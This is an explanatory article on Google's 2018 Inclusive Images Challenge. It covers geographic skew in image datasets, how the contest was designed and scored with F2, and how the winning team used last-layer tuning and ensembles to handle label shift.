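# Google's Inclusive Images Challenge at NeurIPS 2018

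## Why Google held the contest: the geographic skew of image datasets

The Inclusive Images Challenge was a machine-learning competition that Google ran in autumn 2018 on Kaggle, its website for data-science contests, as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual AI research conferences. Entrants trained software to name what is in a photo, using Open Images, a public Google dataset whose photos come mostly from North America and Europe. Google then scored the software on photos that volunteers had contributed from other parts of the world. *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift* (Ostyakov and Nikolenko, 2019) describes the winning entry, which scored 0.3915 on the final test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any adaptation to the new photos, its networks scored about 0.25 on that test, compared with about 0.74 on photos like those they were trained on.

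### How a classifier learns, and what geography does to it

An image classifier takes in a photo as a grid of numbers and gives a score to every label on a fixed list ("dress", "tree", "bus" and so on). The classifier is a network full of adjustable numbers, which are set by training on a large collection of correctly labeled photos rather than by handwritten rules. The network scores a photo, and the training program compares those scores with the correct labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After millions of adjustments, the network has learned which patterns of color and shape go with which labels.

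The model has also learned how common each label is, which mattered a great deal in this contest. If half the training photos show a person and one in ten thousand shows a rickshaw, an unclear shape will get a moderate score for "person" and a score near zero for "rickshaw".

The contest used multi-label classification, in which a photo can have any number of labels, while many image benchmarks use exactly one per photo. A single street scene may be labeled "car", "person", "road" and "tree". Ostyakov and Nikolenko count 7,178 possible labels. A multi-label classifier usually outputs every label that scores above a cutoff, and a cutoff that suits one collection of photos can be too strict or too loose for another.

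Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later test or use it on. Developers usually test a classifier on photos held back at random from their own collection, which doesn't reveal this shift. *Design AI so that it's fair* (Zou and Schiebinger, 2018) points out that these photos are likely to contain the same biases as the rest. A classifier can therefore do very well on this test and badly elsewhere. Out-of-distribution generalization is how well a classifier does on data from a different distribution.

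Geographic shift arises when the training and test photos come from different parts of the world. It can involve two kinds of change. In label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the things they describe look the same. A bicycle looks much the same in Amsterdam and Los Angeles, for example, but appears in far more of Amsterdam's street photos. Appearance shift is a change in how things with the same label look, as with wedding dresses, which are usually white in the United States and often red in India. Real photo collections tend to mix the two, and *GeoNet*, a later benchmark of photos from the United States and Asia, was built to capture both.

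Label shift and appearance shift need different remedies. Under label shift, a classifier can already recognize a bicycle, and only its estimate of how often bicycles occur needs correcting. That correction cannot fix appearance shift, where the classifier has not learned to recognize the object as it looks in the new images.

### The 2017 study behind the contest

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) provided the evidence that this was a practical problem. All six authors worked at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups, and four of them later helped organize the contest. The paper examined the two public datasets that people most often used when they had none of their own. ImageNet, first released in 2009, gives each picture a single label. Open Images, from 2016, is a list of links to about nine million photos, each with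 one or more labels.

Neither dataset records where its photos come from, so the team inferred the country from surrounding text and information about the web address. This worked for roughly 2 million of the 9 million Open Images photos. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and the six best-represented countries, all in North America and Europe, together supplied 60%. China accounted for 1% and India for 2%. The team had expected some skew but wrote that its extent surprised them.

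For ImageNet, they used the 2011 release of 14 million images and could locate a smaller part of it. About 45% of the located images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Zou and Schiebinger compared these figures with population. The United States has 4% of the world's people, and China and India together have 36%. The American share of the located images was therefore about eleven times the country's share of world population, while the combined Chinese and Indian share was about a twelfth of those countries' share.

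Shankar and colleagues note that the creators of both collections had tried to encourage diversity. But builders of such datasets mostly gather pictures from the web, and MIT Technology Review's *AI has a culturally biased worldview* attributes the skew to the dominance of Western images online at the time. Newer and much larger collections have the same problem. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer countries from the captions in three widely used image-caption datasets, looking at 20 everyday things such as houses and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48.0% of the samples they could place, Africa 3.8% and South America 1.8%. Countries with a higher GDP tended to have larger shares (a correlation of 0.82). The shares also varied with the language of the captions, and South America's was 26.4% among Spanish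 captions in one of the datasets.

Geographic skew in a dataset matters if things with the same label look different from place to place, as bridegrooms might in Pakistan and Ohio. To find out whether it did harm, Shankar and colleagues tested two ready-made classifiers of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and one on Open Images. They gathered test photos by asking crdowdsourced workers in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures on the web that matched given labels and came from a community the workers identified with. This went well for "groom, bridegroom", and spot checks turned up pictures of Indian wedding traditions. The workers had trouble finding pictures for "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America", so the list of labels was itself partly American.

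The team then looked at the log-likelihood of the correct label, which is the logarithm of the probability each classifier assigned to it. Low values mean that the classifier gave the right answer almost no probability. Both classifiers gave dramatically lower values to the Hyderabad bridegrooms than to those in the standard test sets. The Open Images classifier showed the same gap for "woman", a label ImageNet lacks.

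The ImageNet classifier tended to label the Hyderabad bridegrooms as chain mail, the armor made of metal rings. It labeled other photos "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment". Unfamiliar clothes may well have misled the classifier, but the team's saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that a classifier's answer depends on most, don't fit that explanation easily. In every case the team examined, the map highlighted the man's face and not his clothes, even though most of the wrong labels were names of clothing. The team called this surprising and did not explain it.

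Because Hyderabad is only one city, the team also collected web photos from 15 countries, using only labels for people, such as "bridegroom", "police officer" and "greengrocer". Photos of American bridegrooms mostly received high confidence scores, while scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied much more. Scores for some other labels hardly differed between countries, so the harm from geographic shift depended on the label.

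The study has limits, several of them stated in the paper. The location data were noisy and covered under a quarter of Open Images, possibly not a representative quarter. Image classifiers also helped select the test photos, because the Hyderabad workers used web search, which relies on them, and the team used a classifier to pick out relevant photos from the 15 countries. This probably hid part of the problem, since a photo that no classifier could recognize as a bridegroom had little chance of getting into the test. More seriously, the study concentrated on labels for people, plotted categories that showed noticeable differences, and gave no overall error rate. It established that geographic shift badly hurts accuracy on some labels, but the effect across thousands of labels remained an open question. A contest with a broad test set and a single score was one way to measure it.

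### Two responses, and why one became a contest

Google announced the contest on September 6, 2018, in *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition*. In it, Doshi (2018), a product manager at the company, described two responses to the skew.

One way to address the skew was to collect broader data. Volunteers could use Google's Crowdsource app to photograph their surroundings and donate the pictures. On December 7, 2018, a month after the contest closed, Batra and Barnes (2018), in *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended*, released more than 478,000 of them. (Google's current description in *Open Images Extended* gives the number as over 382,000.) A large majority came from India, with some from the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. The release improved coverage of India much more than coverage of Ethiopia, which suggests how slowly this method extends coverage to the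 rest of the world.

The other response, and the purpose of the contest, was to look for training methods that cope with skewed data. The case for it rests largely on cost. Large datasets are expensive, as Shankar and colleagues stress, so people with little money fall back on free ones, and are especially likely to do so in the developing countries that the free ones cover worst. These users cannot wait for a balanced dataset. VentureBeat's *Google's Inclusive Images Competition spurs development of less biased image classification AI* (2018), which covered a talk by Pallavi Baljekar, one of the organizers, described the goal as classifiers for situations where collecting data would be difficult or even impossible. *The Inclusive Images Competition* (2019), a later chapter by Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, a group of organizers and leading entrants, gives the aim as methods that generalize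 to places and cultures that the training data barely cover or omit.

Irene Chen and colleagues made a respectable case for the other side in 2018, arguing that where unfairness comes from having too few examples of a group, the remedy is to collect more examples, not to constrain the model. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (Mahadev and Chakravarti, 2021) cites this argument in its study of the contest's fourth-placed entry. If the training photos contain no Ethiopian bridegrooms, a better algorithm cannot supply them. The contest was in effect a bet that skewed data still hold more useful knowledge than ordinary training gets out of them. In July 2018 Zou and Schiebinger had called for work on both data and algorithms. They thought the algorithmic methods promising but said they needed refining and testing in the real world.

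A contest can test many methods on equal terms at little expense. On Kaggle, organizations post data and a problem, and outsiders compete to solve it. The NeurIPS conference (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until late 2018) started its own competition track in 2017. Its chairs, Escalera and Weimer (2018), wrote in *The NIPS '17 Competition* that they had asked what the conference could add when so many contests already existed, and that they hoped to attract unusual problems and new benchmark datasets. For the 2018 track, reviewers accepted eight of 21 proposals, based partly on the quality of the data and whether the contest would promote new models (NIPS, 2018). Inclusive Images ran alongside contests on miniature self-driving taxis and simulated prosthetic legs. Herbrich and Escalera (2020) write in *A Guide to the NeurIPS 2018 Competitions* that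 one important difference between such contests and ordinary benchmarks is that a contest tests a whole system from end to end, which shows whether a method is practical as well as whether it can work at all.

### Fairness as a question about robustness

The contest's full title in the program was "InclusiveImages: A challenge of distributional skew, side information, and global inclusion". "Side information" means data beyond the labeled examples, such as text about the labels. "Distributional skew" comes from robustness research, which measures how far a model's performance falls when the data change, and "global inclusion" comes from fairness research, which examines whom a system serves badly.

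In their summary on the NIPS page, the organizers cite growing concern about fairness in machine learning and say the field needs more empirical grounding and a place to compare methods head to head. They focus on one measurable case, in which training photos lack the geographic diversity a model will encounter in use. The reasoning is that a classifier serves people badly when its training photos leave out the places where they live, so one that performs well on photos from those places should serve them better.

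A test of geographic shift is practical because it needs only correctly labelled photos from other regions. Many methods for reducing bias, by contrast, need accurate records of people's ethnicity or gender, which Zou and Schiebinger list as an open problem, and require the designer to decide in advance which biases to avoid.

Robustness to geography is only part of fairness. The organizers warned that winning solutions would not necessarily be fair in every respect, as Mahadev and Chakravarti note, and a test the two ran supports the warning. They ran the fourth-placed classifier on 74 portraits of men and women of African, East Asian and European descent, comparing its scores for "man" and "boy" with its scores for "woman" and "girl". It classified all 33 men correctly but misclassified 23 of the 41 women, and it did worst on people of African descent. The sample is small, and the classifier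 was not built for this task. Still, men and women live in the same places, so a score for geographic shift was unlikely to reveal a gap in accuracy between them.

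## How the contest worked: data, stages, scoring and rules

Teams trained their classifiers on part of Open Images and tested them on a first set of volunteers' photos, called Stage 1. They had to lock their models before Google released a second set, Stage 2, which decided the ranking.

### The training photos

The training set held 1,743,042 photos, about a fifth of Open Images, according to *Inclusive images challenge*, a blog post on phun.me by an entrant who finished 24th. It was probably the part of Open Images that had bounding boxes, or rectangles drawn around the objects in a photo. The contest data included 14,610,229 boxes, according to the same post. The dataset catalog for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists nearly the same totals for version 4 of Open Images: 14.6 million boxes on 1.74 million training photos.

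Besides the boxes, the photos came with about 8.0 million labels from people, between four and five per photo, and another 15.3 million from software, each with a confidence score. Unlike the labels, the boxes showed where each object was, and professional annotators had drawn most of them by hand. But the boxes covered only 600 kinds of object, while the contest scored 7,178 labels. For most labels, a classifier therefore had to infer which part of the picture the label referred to.

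Entrants had to decide how far to trust each source of labels. One entrant, writing on phun.me, first used all of them. In a second attempt, the entrant gave every human label a confidence of 1, kept the software's scores for machine labels, and rated each boxed object by the size of its box, then added up the ratings for each label on a photo and dropped the labels with low totals. The resulting classifier was good at common labels such as "person" and "clothing" but missed more specific ones, which lowered its contest score.

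### How volunteers made the test photos

The photos for both test stages came from Crowdsource, an app that Google launched in 2016 to collect data for machine learning. Its users do short tasks, such as checking a translation or reading a handwritten word, and earn levels and badges. In one task, Image Capture, they photograph their surroundings. *Crowdsource by Google* (Sarin, Pipatsrisawat and colleagues, 2019) reports that the app had 3 million users in 190 countries by 2019.

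Image Capture asks users for separate consent to use the phone's camera, to let Google use the photos, and to let Google release them publicly. The app blurs faces and removes detailed location data before it uploads a photo. The only location Google keeps is the country of upload, which it infers from the phone's internet address. This is less precise than a GPS position, and it would be wrong for a holiday photo uploaded after returning home. Still, it gives every photo a country, whereas Shankar and colleagues could locate fewer than a quarter of the photos in Open Images.

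Google also needed labels for what each photo showed. *Crowdsourcing Images for Global Diversity* (Long, Gaur and colleagues, 2019) reports that volunteers tagged their own pictures with keywords. VentureBeat's article on Baljekar's talk says instead that software on the phone wrote captions. Google's description of Open Images Extended, a larger collection it later released from the same app, supports the first account. For that collection, Google matched users' tags to Open Images labels, ran its own models on the photos to suggest more labels, and had human annotators check both kinds of suggestion. VentureBeat adds that the contest photos went through a second check to make sure the labels for people were right.

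In Open Images Extended, annotators rejected 15% of the labels that came from users' tags and 11% of those from other sources, such as Google's models. But they could only accept or reject labels that had already been suggested. If neither the volunteer nor the software had suggested "basket", a basket in plain view went unlabeled, and a contest entry that correctly named it would lose points. Google's models may well have missed more in photos from the places that training data covers worst, although the volunteers' tags would have made up for some of this.

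The test photos probably differed from the training photos in more than geography. Google describes the images in Open Images Extended as simpler on average than those in the core dataset, often with a single object in the center. If the contest photos went through the app's usual processing, they also had blurred faces, which could make labels such as "man" and "girl" harder to predict in any country. The classifier that Shankar and colleagues examined had relied mostly on faces. A lower score on the test photos than on the training photos could therefore partly reflect differences unrelated to geography.

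### Two stages and a lock

Stage 1 had about 33,000 photos according to Ostyakov and Nikolenko, and 32,000 according to VentureBeat. Teams ran their classifiers on these photos, submitted the predicted labels, and saw their scores on a public leaderboard. They could not get this feedback from held-back Open Images photos.

The organizers also released the correct labels for 1,000 of the Stage 1 photos (the tuning labels). Entrants could use these to see what their classifiers got wrong on the new photos. They could also train further on them, as the leading teams did. But 1,000 photos were too few to train a network on every category. At four labels per photo, they would supply only 4,000 labels, so thousands of the 7,178 categories could not have appeared.

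A team that submits many versions of a classifier to a public leaderboard and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a version that suits the leaderboard's photos partly by luck. The tuning labels made this problem worse because they let teams fit their models directly to Stage 1. A high Stage 1 score might therefore mean only that a team had fitted its model to a different region's photos.

Stage 2 tested whether models could cope with new places without being adjusted for them. Google drew its photos, about 100,000 according to VentureBeat, from a third geographic distribution and released them only after teams had uploaded their final models. A team that had the photos earlier could have labeled some of them by hand, or noticed that its classifier found many motorcycles and adjusted it to expect them.

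Doshi's announcement called the geographic distributions of the two test sets unrevealed, but it included a world map for each showing roughly where the photos came from. Ostyakov and Nikolenko used those maps to help plan their final entry.

### The rules

Entrants could not start from pretrained models, which are networks already trained on other photos. Most developers do start from one, and Mahadev and Chakravarti note that this often works better than training from scratch on a smaller dataset. The ban made entries easier to compare, because a pretrained model would have brought in knowledge from photos outside Open Images, and nobody could have told whether a team had won through a better method or a better starting point. But it also made the contest less like ordinary practice. A developer with little money, the kind of user the organizers had in mind, would probably download a free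 pretrained network. Entrants had to pay for the training themselves, and the winning model took about 30 days to train on a server with eight graphics processors.

The rules also banned outside image datasets. Otherwise, a team could have collected a few hundred thousand photos from India or Brazil and trained a model on them. The team might have won, but its result would have shown only that broader data help.

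Predictions also had to be based on the image alone, not on metadata such as where it was taken. A classifier given the country could have adjusted its predictions accordingly, making "rickshaw" more likely in one country and "snow" more likely in another. This can be sensible in a product, but many photos lack location data, and it would not make the classifier better at recognizing what is in the picture.

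According to the phun.me author, entrants also could not use the Open Images label hierarchy, in which a bus, for instance, is a kind of vehicle. With the hierarchy, a team could have added "vehicle" to every photo labeled "bus" without its network learning anything. This might not have raised scores, because the correct labels did not follow the hierarchy consistently. Ostyakov and Nikolenko found two similar photos of public transport, one with the label "vehicle" and one without.

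The organizers allowed one outside source, the text of Wikipedia, which was the "side information" in the contest's full title. Text can show which labels belong together. In phun.me's example, a person and a shopkeeper make sense in one photo, but a horse and a shopkeeper do not. In principle, text could also describe things missing from the training photos. An article about weddings may mention a red sari even if nearly every bride in the photos wears white. But it is hard to turn such a description into something an image classifier can use, and the phun.me author, who read other entrants' write-ups afterwards, did not see many that had used the text.

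### The F2 score

For each photo, the contest compared the labels a classifier predicted with the correct ones. Precision (P) is the share of the predicted labels that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct labels that the classifier predicted. The F2 score combines them:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

It runs from 0 to 1 and gives recall more weight. The final score was the mean over all the photos.

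An example on phun.me is a tuning photo with four correct labels: "person", "shopkeeper", "grocery store" and "supermarket". The author's classifier at first predicted "person", "clothing" and "footwear". Only "person" is correct, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/4. The score is (5 × 1/3 × 1/4) / (4/3 + 1/4), or about 0.26. After further training, the classifier predicted "person", "clothing", "grocery store" and "supermarket". Three of these four labels are correct, so precision, recall and the score are all 0.75.

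In terms of counts, the score is five times the number of correct predictions, divided by the number of predictions plus four times the number of correct labels. For the second set of predictions this gives 15/(4 + 16), again 0.75. If the classifier adds a fifth label, the score rises to 20/21, or about 0.95, if the label is right, and falls to 15/21, or about 0.71, if it is wrong. The extra guess therefore raises the score on average if it has more than a 15% chance of being right. The threshold is lower when the current score is lower, and for a photo on which a classifier scores 0.4, it is 8%.

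To score well, an entry therefore had to include labels even when they were uncertain, and it needed realistic estimates of how likely each label was. Label shift could lower its score. For example, a classifier that put the chance of "supermarket" at 2%, as in its training photos, would omit the label even in a region where the true chance was 20%.

The emphasis on recall suited test photos with incomplete lists of labels. The shopkeeper was presumably wearing clothes, so "clothing" was correct but counted as an error, and a metric that penalized false positives more heavily would have lowered scores more for such answers. Other labels were almost impossible to get right. Ostyakov and Nikolenko point to a photo whose correct labels included "Boeing 737 next generation", and they think such oddities partly explain why even the best scores were low. Mahadev and Chakravarti found the test photos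 too noisy to use in their study of fairness. An F2 score of 0.4 in this contest is therefore better compared with other entries' scores than with a perfect 1.

The score was an average over photos, so every photo counted equally. Countries that supplied many photos therefore influenced the result more than those that supplied few, and common labels mattered far more than rare ones. An entry could rank near the top and still do badly on photos from a country that supplied few.

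### Dates, prizes and turnout

The contest opened on September 5, 2018, a day before Google announced it. Doshi gives November 5 as the deadline for results and November 6 as the release date for the final test set. The conference program on the NIPS page lists November 9 as the end of the contest. The winners' server took 24 hours to process the new photos, so a few days were enough.

Baljekar outlined the results in a talk on December 2. The NeurIPS (2018) schedule allotted the contest 75 minutes on December 7, mostly for competitors' presentations.

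Doshi promised top-ranking competitors travel grants to the conference. The NIPS page lists no prize for the contest, although it lists prizes for most of the others that year. But *Inclusive Images Challenge*, a page from the makers of Albumentations, an image-processing library that the winners used, lists an advertised prize pool of $25,000.

Reports of the turnout differ widely. Albumentations lists 148 competitors in 109 teams but does not specify a stage. MIT Technology Review reported submissions from over 100 participants, which fits that count. VentureBeat reported 400 teams in the first stage. The Albumentations figures are the most exact, but they do not rule out a larger field in Stage 1.

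### The photos Google released afterwards

Google had said at the start that it would release a larger set of volunteers' photos after the contest. It released that set, Open Images Extended, on the day of the competitors' presentations, with all faces blurred. Batra and Barnes list its main subjects as household objects, plants and animals, food, and people in various professions. The photos came from more than 70 countries, and Sarin and colleagues estimate that the set increased the representation of the Indian subcontinent in Open Images by 250%.

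The collection has since shrunk by about a fifth, and Google's *From the people, to the people* gives a figure in between, 420,000 photos. Contributors can have their photos deleted from Google's database, which may explain part of the difference. The photos were released too late for any entrant to train on them, and their mix of countries doesn't show the mix in the contest's test sets, which Google put together separately.

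## What the leading entries did and how they scored

Ostyakov and Nikolenko, of Samsung's AI center in Moscow, won the contest. They trained six standard networks on its photos from Open Images, retrained the last layer of each on the tuning labels from Stage 1, and averaged the predictions. Most of their improvement over ordinary training came from retraining the last layer.

### How the winners trained their networks

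All six networks were convolutional, the standard design for image classification at the time. A convolutional network passes small filters over a photo. Its first layers pick out edges and patches of color, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as wheels or faces. The result is a list of numbers, called features, that summarizes the photo. The last layer turns the features into a score for each of the 7,178 labels.

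The team chose designs that had done well on ImageNet: ResNet101, ResNet152, DenseNet121, SE-Net 154, NASNet-A-Large and PNASNet-5-Large. The rules banned pretrained models, so the team trained every network from scratch. It shrank each photo to 224 by 224 pixels and held back 100,000 training photos as a validation set. When the score on that set stopped improving, the training program halved the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. The team also used dropout, a common technique that ignores a random share of the features at each step, in this case 30%, to keep a network from depending too heavily on any one of them.

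At this point the six networks scored similarly, between 0.680 and 0.716 on the validation set and between 0.224 and 0.242 on Stage 2. Ostyakov and Nikolenko write that the validation scores correlate strongly with the networks' published ImageNet results, but in their own figures the correlation is about −0.4. DenseNet121 had the lowest ImageNet score of the six and the highest validation score, while NASNet-A-Large came second on ImageNet and last on the validation set. Six networks are too few to establish a pattern.

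### Tuning on 1,000 photos

Last-layer tuning leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the network extracts the same features but converts them into label scores differently. For example, if supermarkets are more common in the new photos, the tuned layer can give "supermarket" a higher score for the same features.

The team also adapted each network's batch normalization statistics, the averages and spreads that many layers use to rescale their values. These statistics come from the training photos and may not suit photos from elsewhere, and updating them corrects the mismatch.

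A network trained on so few photos can overfit, meaning it memorizes its examples and learns little that applies to others. The last layer of a ResNet uses about 14.7 million adjustable numbers to turn 2,048 features into 7,178 scores, easily enough to memorize 1,000 photos.

To reduce this risk, the team used cross-validation, splitting the tuning photos at random into ten sets of 100, called folds. In the standard procedure, ten copies of a network each train on nine folds and are checked on the remaining one, which is different for each copy. This produced ten slightly different versions of each network, and the team averaged their predictions.

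The team also used augmentation, which means altering photos at random during training. Each photo had a separate 50% chance of undergoing each of these changes: a flip, a 90-degree turn, a rotation of up to 45 degrees, a shift of up to a tenth of its size, an enlargement or reduction of up to a fifth, and a change of colors. Less often, the team added noise, blurred the photo or changed its brightness. The results could look odd (an upside-down bus, for instance), but the labels were still correct and the network rarely saw exactly the same picture twice.

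### Mixing in the old photos and averaging the models

Tuning sharply lowered the networks' scores on the validation set. To limit the drop, the team tuned some versions on a mixture of validation photos and tuning photos. A number called alpha set the probability that an example came from the validation set. At 0.5, half the examples came from each set, but because the validation set was 100 times larger, a given tuning photo came up about 100 times as often as a given validation photo.

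The team grouped models with the same alpha and averaged each group equally. The final prediction was a weighted average of the groups. To choose the weights, the team looked for combinations that would still hold first place on the Stage 1 leaderboard, then took the one with the best validation score. The organizers' maps suggested that Stage 2 would resemble Stage 1 more than the training data, but the team wanted some protection in case Stage 2 included regions that the training photos covered well.

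Ostyakov and Nikolenko mention five groups in their text, but their results table lists four, with weights that add up to 1. According to phun.me, the winning entry had about 300 models, which would fit six networks, ten folds and five groups. The fifth group may have had no weight in the final average.

Training took a month on eight graphics processors, or about 240 processor-days, and classifying each Stage 2 photo took a little under a second. That speed is manageable for a contest but slow for a free app with millions of users.

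### What each step added

The table gives the winners' F2 scores, rounded to three decimals. The "groups" are averages of several networks.

| Model | Validation set | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Weight in final ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5-Large, untuned | 0.713 | 0.330 | 0.242 | – |
| PNASNet-5-Large, tuned | 0.396 | 0.534 | 0.361 | – |
| Untuned group | 0.741 | 0.336 | 0.248 | 0.05 |
| Tuned group, alpha = 0 | 0.358 | 0.573 | 0.382 | 0.60 |
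| Tuned group, alpha = 0.5 | 0.715 | 0.550 | 0.347 | 0.30 |
| Tuned group, alpha = 0.9 | 0.747 | 0.445 | 0.290 | 0.05 |
| Final ensemble | 0.625 | 0.576 | 0.392 | – |

Tuning raised the Stage 2 score of PNASNet-5-Large by about half, from 0.242 to 0.361. Averaging the networks with alpha at 0 raised the score to 0.382, and adding the other groups raised it to 0.392. Tuning one network accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain. Without tuning, the group average scored only 0.006 higher than PNASNet-5-Large alone.

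According to Ostyakov and Nikolenko, the tuned PNASNet-5-Large alone would have placed fourth. It was probably an average of ten tuned copies, so "single model" here means a single network design. They chose it as the best after seeing the Stage 2 scores. Going by Stage 1, they would have chosen NASNet-A-Large, which scored 0.544 there but 0.355 on Stage 2. The difference between the two networks on Stage 2 is small. A developer with little money could reasonably stop at one network, since the rest of the ensemble added only 0.031 to the score and required several times as much computation.

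After tuning, the six networks' Stage 2 scores varied more than before, ranging from 0.309 to 0.361. Their Stage 1 scores, which all fell between 0.521 and 0.544, did little to predict this. ResNet152 slightly outscored ResNet101 on Stage 1 but came last on Stage 2. The validation set was a better guide. Networks that kept the most accuracy on the old photos after tuning also tended to do best on Stage 2, though six networks are too few to be sure of the pattern. Because alpha was 0, the tuning did not use those photos, so accuracy on them was a fair test of how much each network had retained.

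Tuning also made PNASNet-5-Large much worse at labeling the kind of photo it had first learned from, and its validation score fell from 0.713 to 0.396. The group with alpha at 0.5 avoided most of this loss. Compared with the group at 0, it scored about 0.035 lower on Stage 2 but 0.357 higher on the validation set. Someone who needs one classifier for users in both Ohio and Hyderabad would probably choose 0.5, even though 0 scored higher in the contest.

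The benefit of mixing is somewhat uncertain because the team tuned these models on the same validation photos it used to score them. Some of the 0.715 may come from memorized answers. The group with alpha at 0.9 even outscored the untuned group on the validation set, which could be a real improvement or a result of this overlap. The final ensemble's 0.625 has the same problem because the mixed groups contributed to it.

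The Stage 1 scores probably overstate the entry's performance too, since the team also used the Stage 1 leaderboard to choose its weights. Memorizing the 1,000 tuning photos could have added at most about 0.015, even if the leaderboard counted them, because they made up only about 3% of the total. Fitting the models to the mix of labels in Stage 1 probably raised the scores more. The ensemble's Stage 2 score is the most reliable figure in the table.

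VentureBeat reported that the top three teams' systems kept relatively high accuracy in both stages, but the winners' score fell by 32%, from 0.576 in Stage 1 to 0.392 in Stage 2. The untuned group, which had learned nothing from Stage 1, fell by 26%. Stage 2 therefore seems to have been harder for any network trained on Open Images, and much of the winners' drop may not have been due to overfitting.

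The final ensemble closed about 29% of the gap between the untuned group's Stage 2 score and the validation score of 0.741. This gap is a rough measure, because noisy labels in the test sets probably prevent any classifier from scoring 0.741.

### The other entries

The second-placed entrant, vecxoz, combined the established networks ResNet50, InceptionV3 and InceptionResNetV2. According to phun.me, this entry used augmentation during both training and testing. In test-time augmentation, the classifier labels several altered copies of a photo and averages the results, so its answer depends less on how the photographer framed the subject.

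The third-placed team was WorldWideInclusive, according to Albumentations. VentureBeat reported that the top three teams all combined several networks and used augmentation. If PNASNet-5-Large would have come fourth with 0.361, the second and third entries must have scored between about 0.36 and 0.39. The winners therefore led by at most about 0.03, roughly what their ensemble added to their best network.

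Azat Davletshin came fourth with a single SE-ResNet101 network, trained from scratch on about 18,000 Open Images labels, although the contest scored only 7,178. The network could learn distinctions from the extra labels that also helped it predict the scored ones. Davletshin augmented the training photos with random crops and horizontal flips, and used crops again in testing.

The entry's most unusual feature was its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Multi-label classifiers usually treat every label as a separate yes-or-no question. Mahadev and Chakravarti report that Davletshin instead used a version of the softmax loss, which is standard for photos with exactly one label. Softmax converts the network's raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

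share of label k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_k is the raw score for label k, and the sum runs over all labels. Raising one label's share lowers the others'. The usual extension to several labels splits the target equally, so each correct label on a photo with four correct labels has a target share of 1/4.

This could help with unfamiliar photos. When a classifier scores each label separately, an unfamiliar photo may get low scores for every label, and few or none will pass the cutoff. Softmax shares depend on how a photo's labels score relative to one another, so a general drop in the scores matters less. But a softmax network still learns which labels were common in training, so it remains vulnerable to label shift. Mahadev and Chakravarti describe the loss as a way to reduce the effect of distributional skew, but they do not compare it with the ordinary loss, so its contribution to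 fourth place is unclear.

Ostyakov and Nikolenko, the winners, write that their simple approach did better than attempts based on advanced domain adaptation, a family of methods for adapting a model to a new kind of data. Some of these methods train a network to produce features that look the same whichever collection a photo comes from. Others change photos from one collection to match the visual style of another. The winners give no scores for these attempts, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They credit much of their success to the resemblance between Stage 1 and Stage 2, and they do not conclude that domain adaptation is useless.

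The phun.me author's entry used DenseNet121, one of the winners' network designs, and also retrained the last layer on the tuning labels. It scored 0.192 and finished 24th, which earned a silver medal on Kaggle. The winners' DenseNet121 beat that score even before tuning, with 0.227 on Stage 2, and reached 0.337 after tuning.

Several differences could explain this. The author had first trained on a filtered set of labels that left out many specific ones, and used one model, while the winners averaged ten. The author listed augmentation and ensembles as things to try next. The two entries may also have used different cutoffs for deciding which labels to output, which can change an F2 score considerably. The final ranking depended on general skill at building classifiers as well as on how well an entry performed on images from new places.

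### How the organizers presented the results

The contest opened the NeurIPS competition track in Montreal on the morning of December 7, 2018. The NeurIPS schedule lists Ostyakov, Weimin Wang, Nawazuddin Mohammed, David Austin and three of the organizers as speakers. *A Guide to the NeurIPS 2018 Competitions* dates the presentations of all eight contests it covers to December 8, but the track ran over two days.

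NIPS had said it would invite organizers and participants to write up their contests for a book. James Atwood, Sculley and nine colleagues wrote the official account of Inclusive Images, which fills pages 155 to 186 of that book, *The NeurIPS '18 Competition*. Atwood, the first author, was one of five organizers who contributed, along with six competitors. The chapter explains why and how the organizers designed the contest, presents reports from the top three competitors, and gives the organizers' general conclusions.

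According to VentureBeat, Baljekar said in the December 2 talk that even a small, diverse set of data could improve performance on new distributions. The winners' results support this, at least for a new distribution that resembles the small set. MIT Technology Review reported a more modest conclusion from the same talk, that the winners had taken small steps toward more inclusive systems.

The talk also included a test on two wedding photos, which Google researchers had first given to a ready-made classifier. The classifier produced labels including "dress", "wedding" and "bride" for a white bride in a Western wedding dress. It produced "clothing", "event" and "performance art" for an Indian bride in traditional dress, and missed the person altogether. The top five contest entries recognized that the photos showed a person, but only one recognized the Indian bride as a bride, according to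 MIT Technology Review.

One photo is weak evidence about thousands of labels, but it illustrates how a classifier can get a good F2 score and still miss an important label. If the correct labels are "person", "clothing", "dress" and "bride", a classifier that predicts only the first three scores 15/19, or about 0.79, even though it misses "bride", the most important label in the picture. Predicting "person" also does not prove that a network can handle unfamiliar wedding clothes, because people appear in so many photos that a classifier built for this contest could often include the label on a weak hint and be right.

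## What kind of shift the scores measured

Without tuning, the winners' best network lost two-thirds of its score between the validation set and Stage 2. Ostyakov and Nikolenko attribute most of this loss to label shift. They write that label frequencies differed widely between the training and test sets, while the images for a given label changed much less. They show examples of appearance shift for "public transport" and "fish", but say such cases were hard to find.

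They reached this diagnosis by looking through the photos, and their paper gives no label frequencies. Inspecting photos by eye may also understate appearance shift, because a person can recognize a bus in any country and may not notice the differences that cause a network to make errors. The success of last-layer tuning is better evidence of label shift, since that method suits label shift much better than appearance shift.

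### Why retraining the last layer corrects label shift

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, separates what a photo shows from how common a label is:

odds of the label, given the photo = overall odds of the label × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the label applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a given kind of photo appears among photos with the label than among photos without it. Under pure label shift, the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the label's overall odds change, so multiplying the classifier's odds by the new overall odds and dividing by the old ones corrects them.

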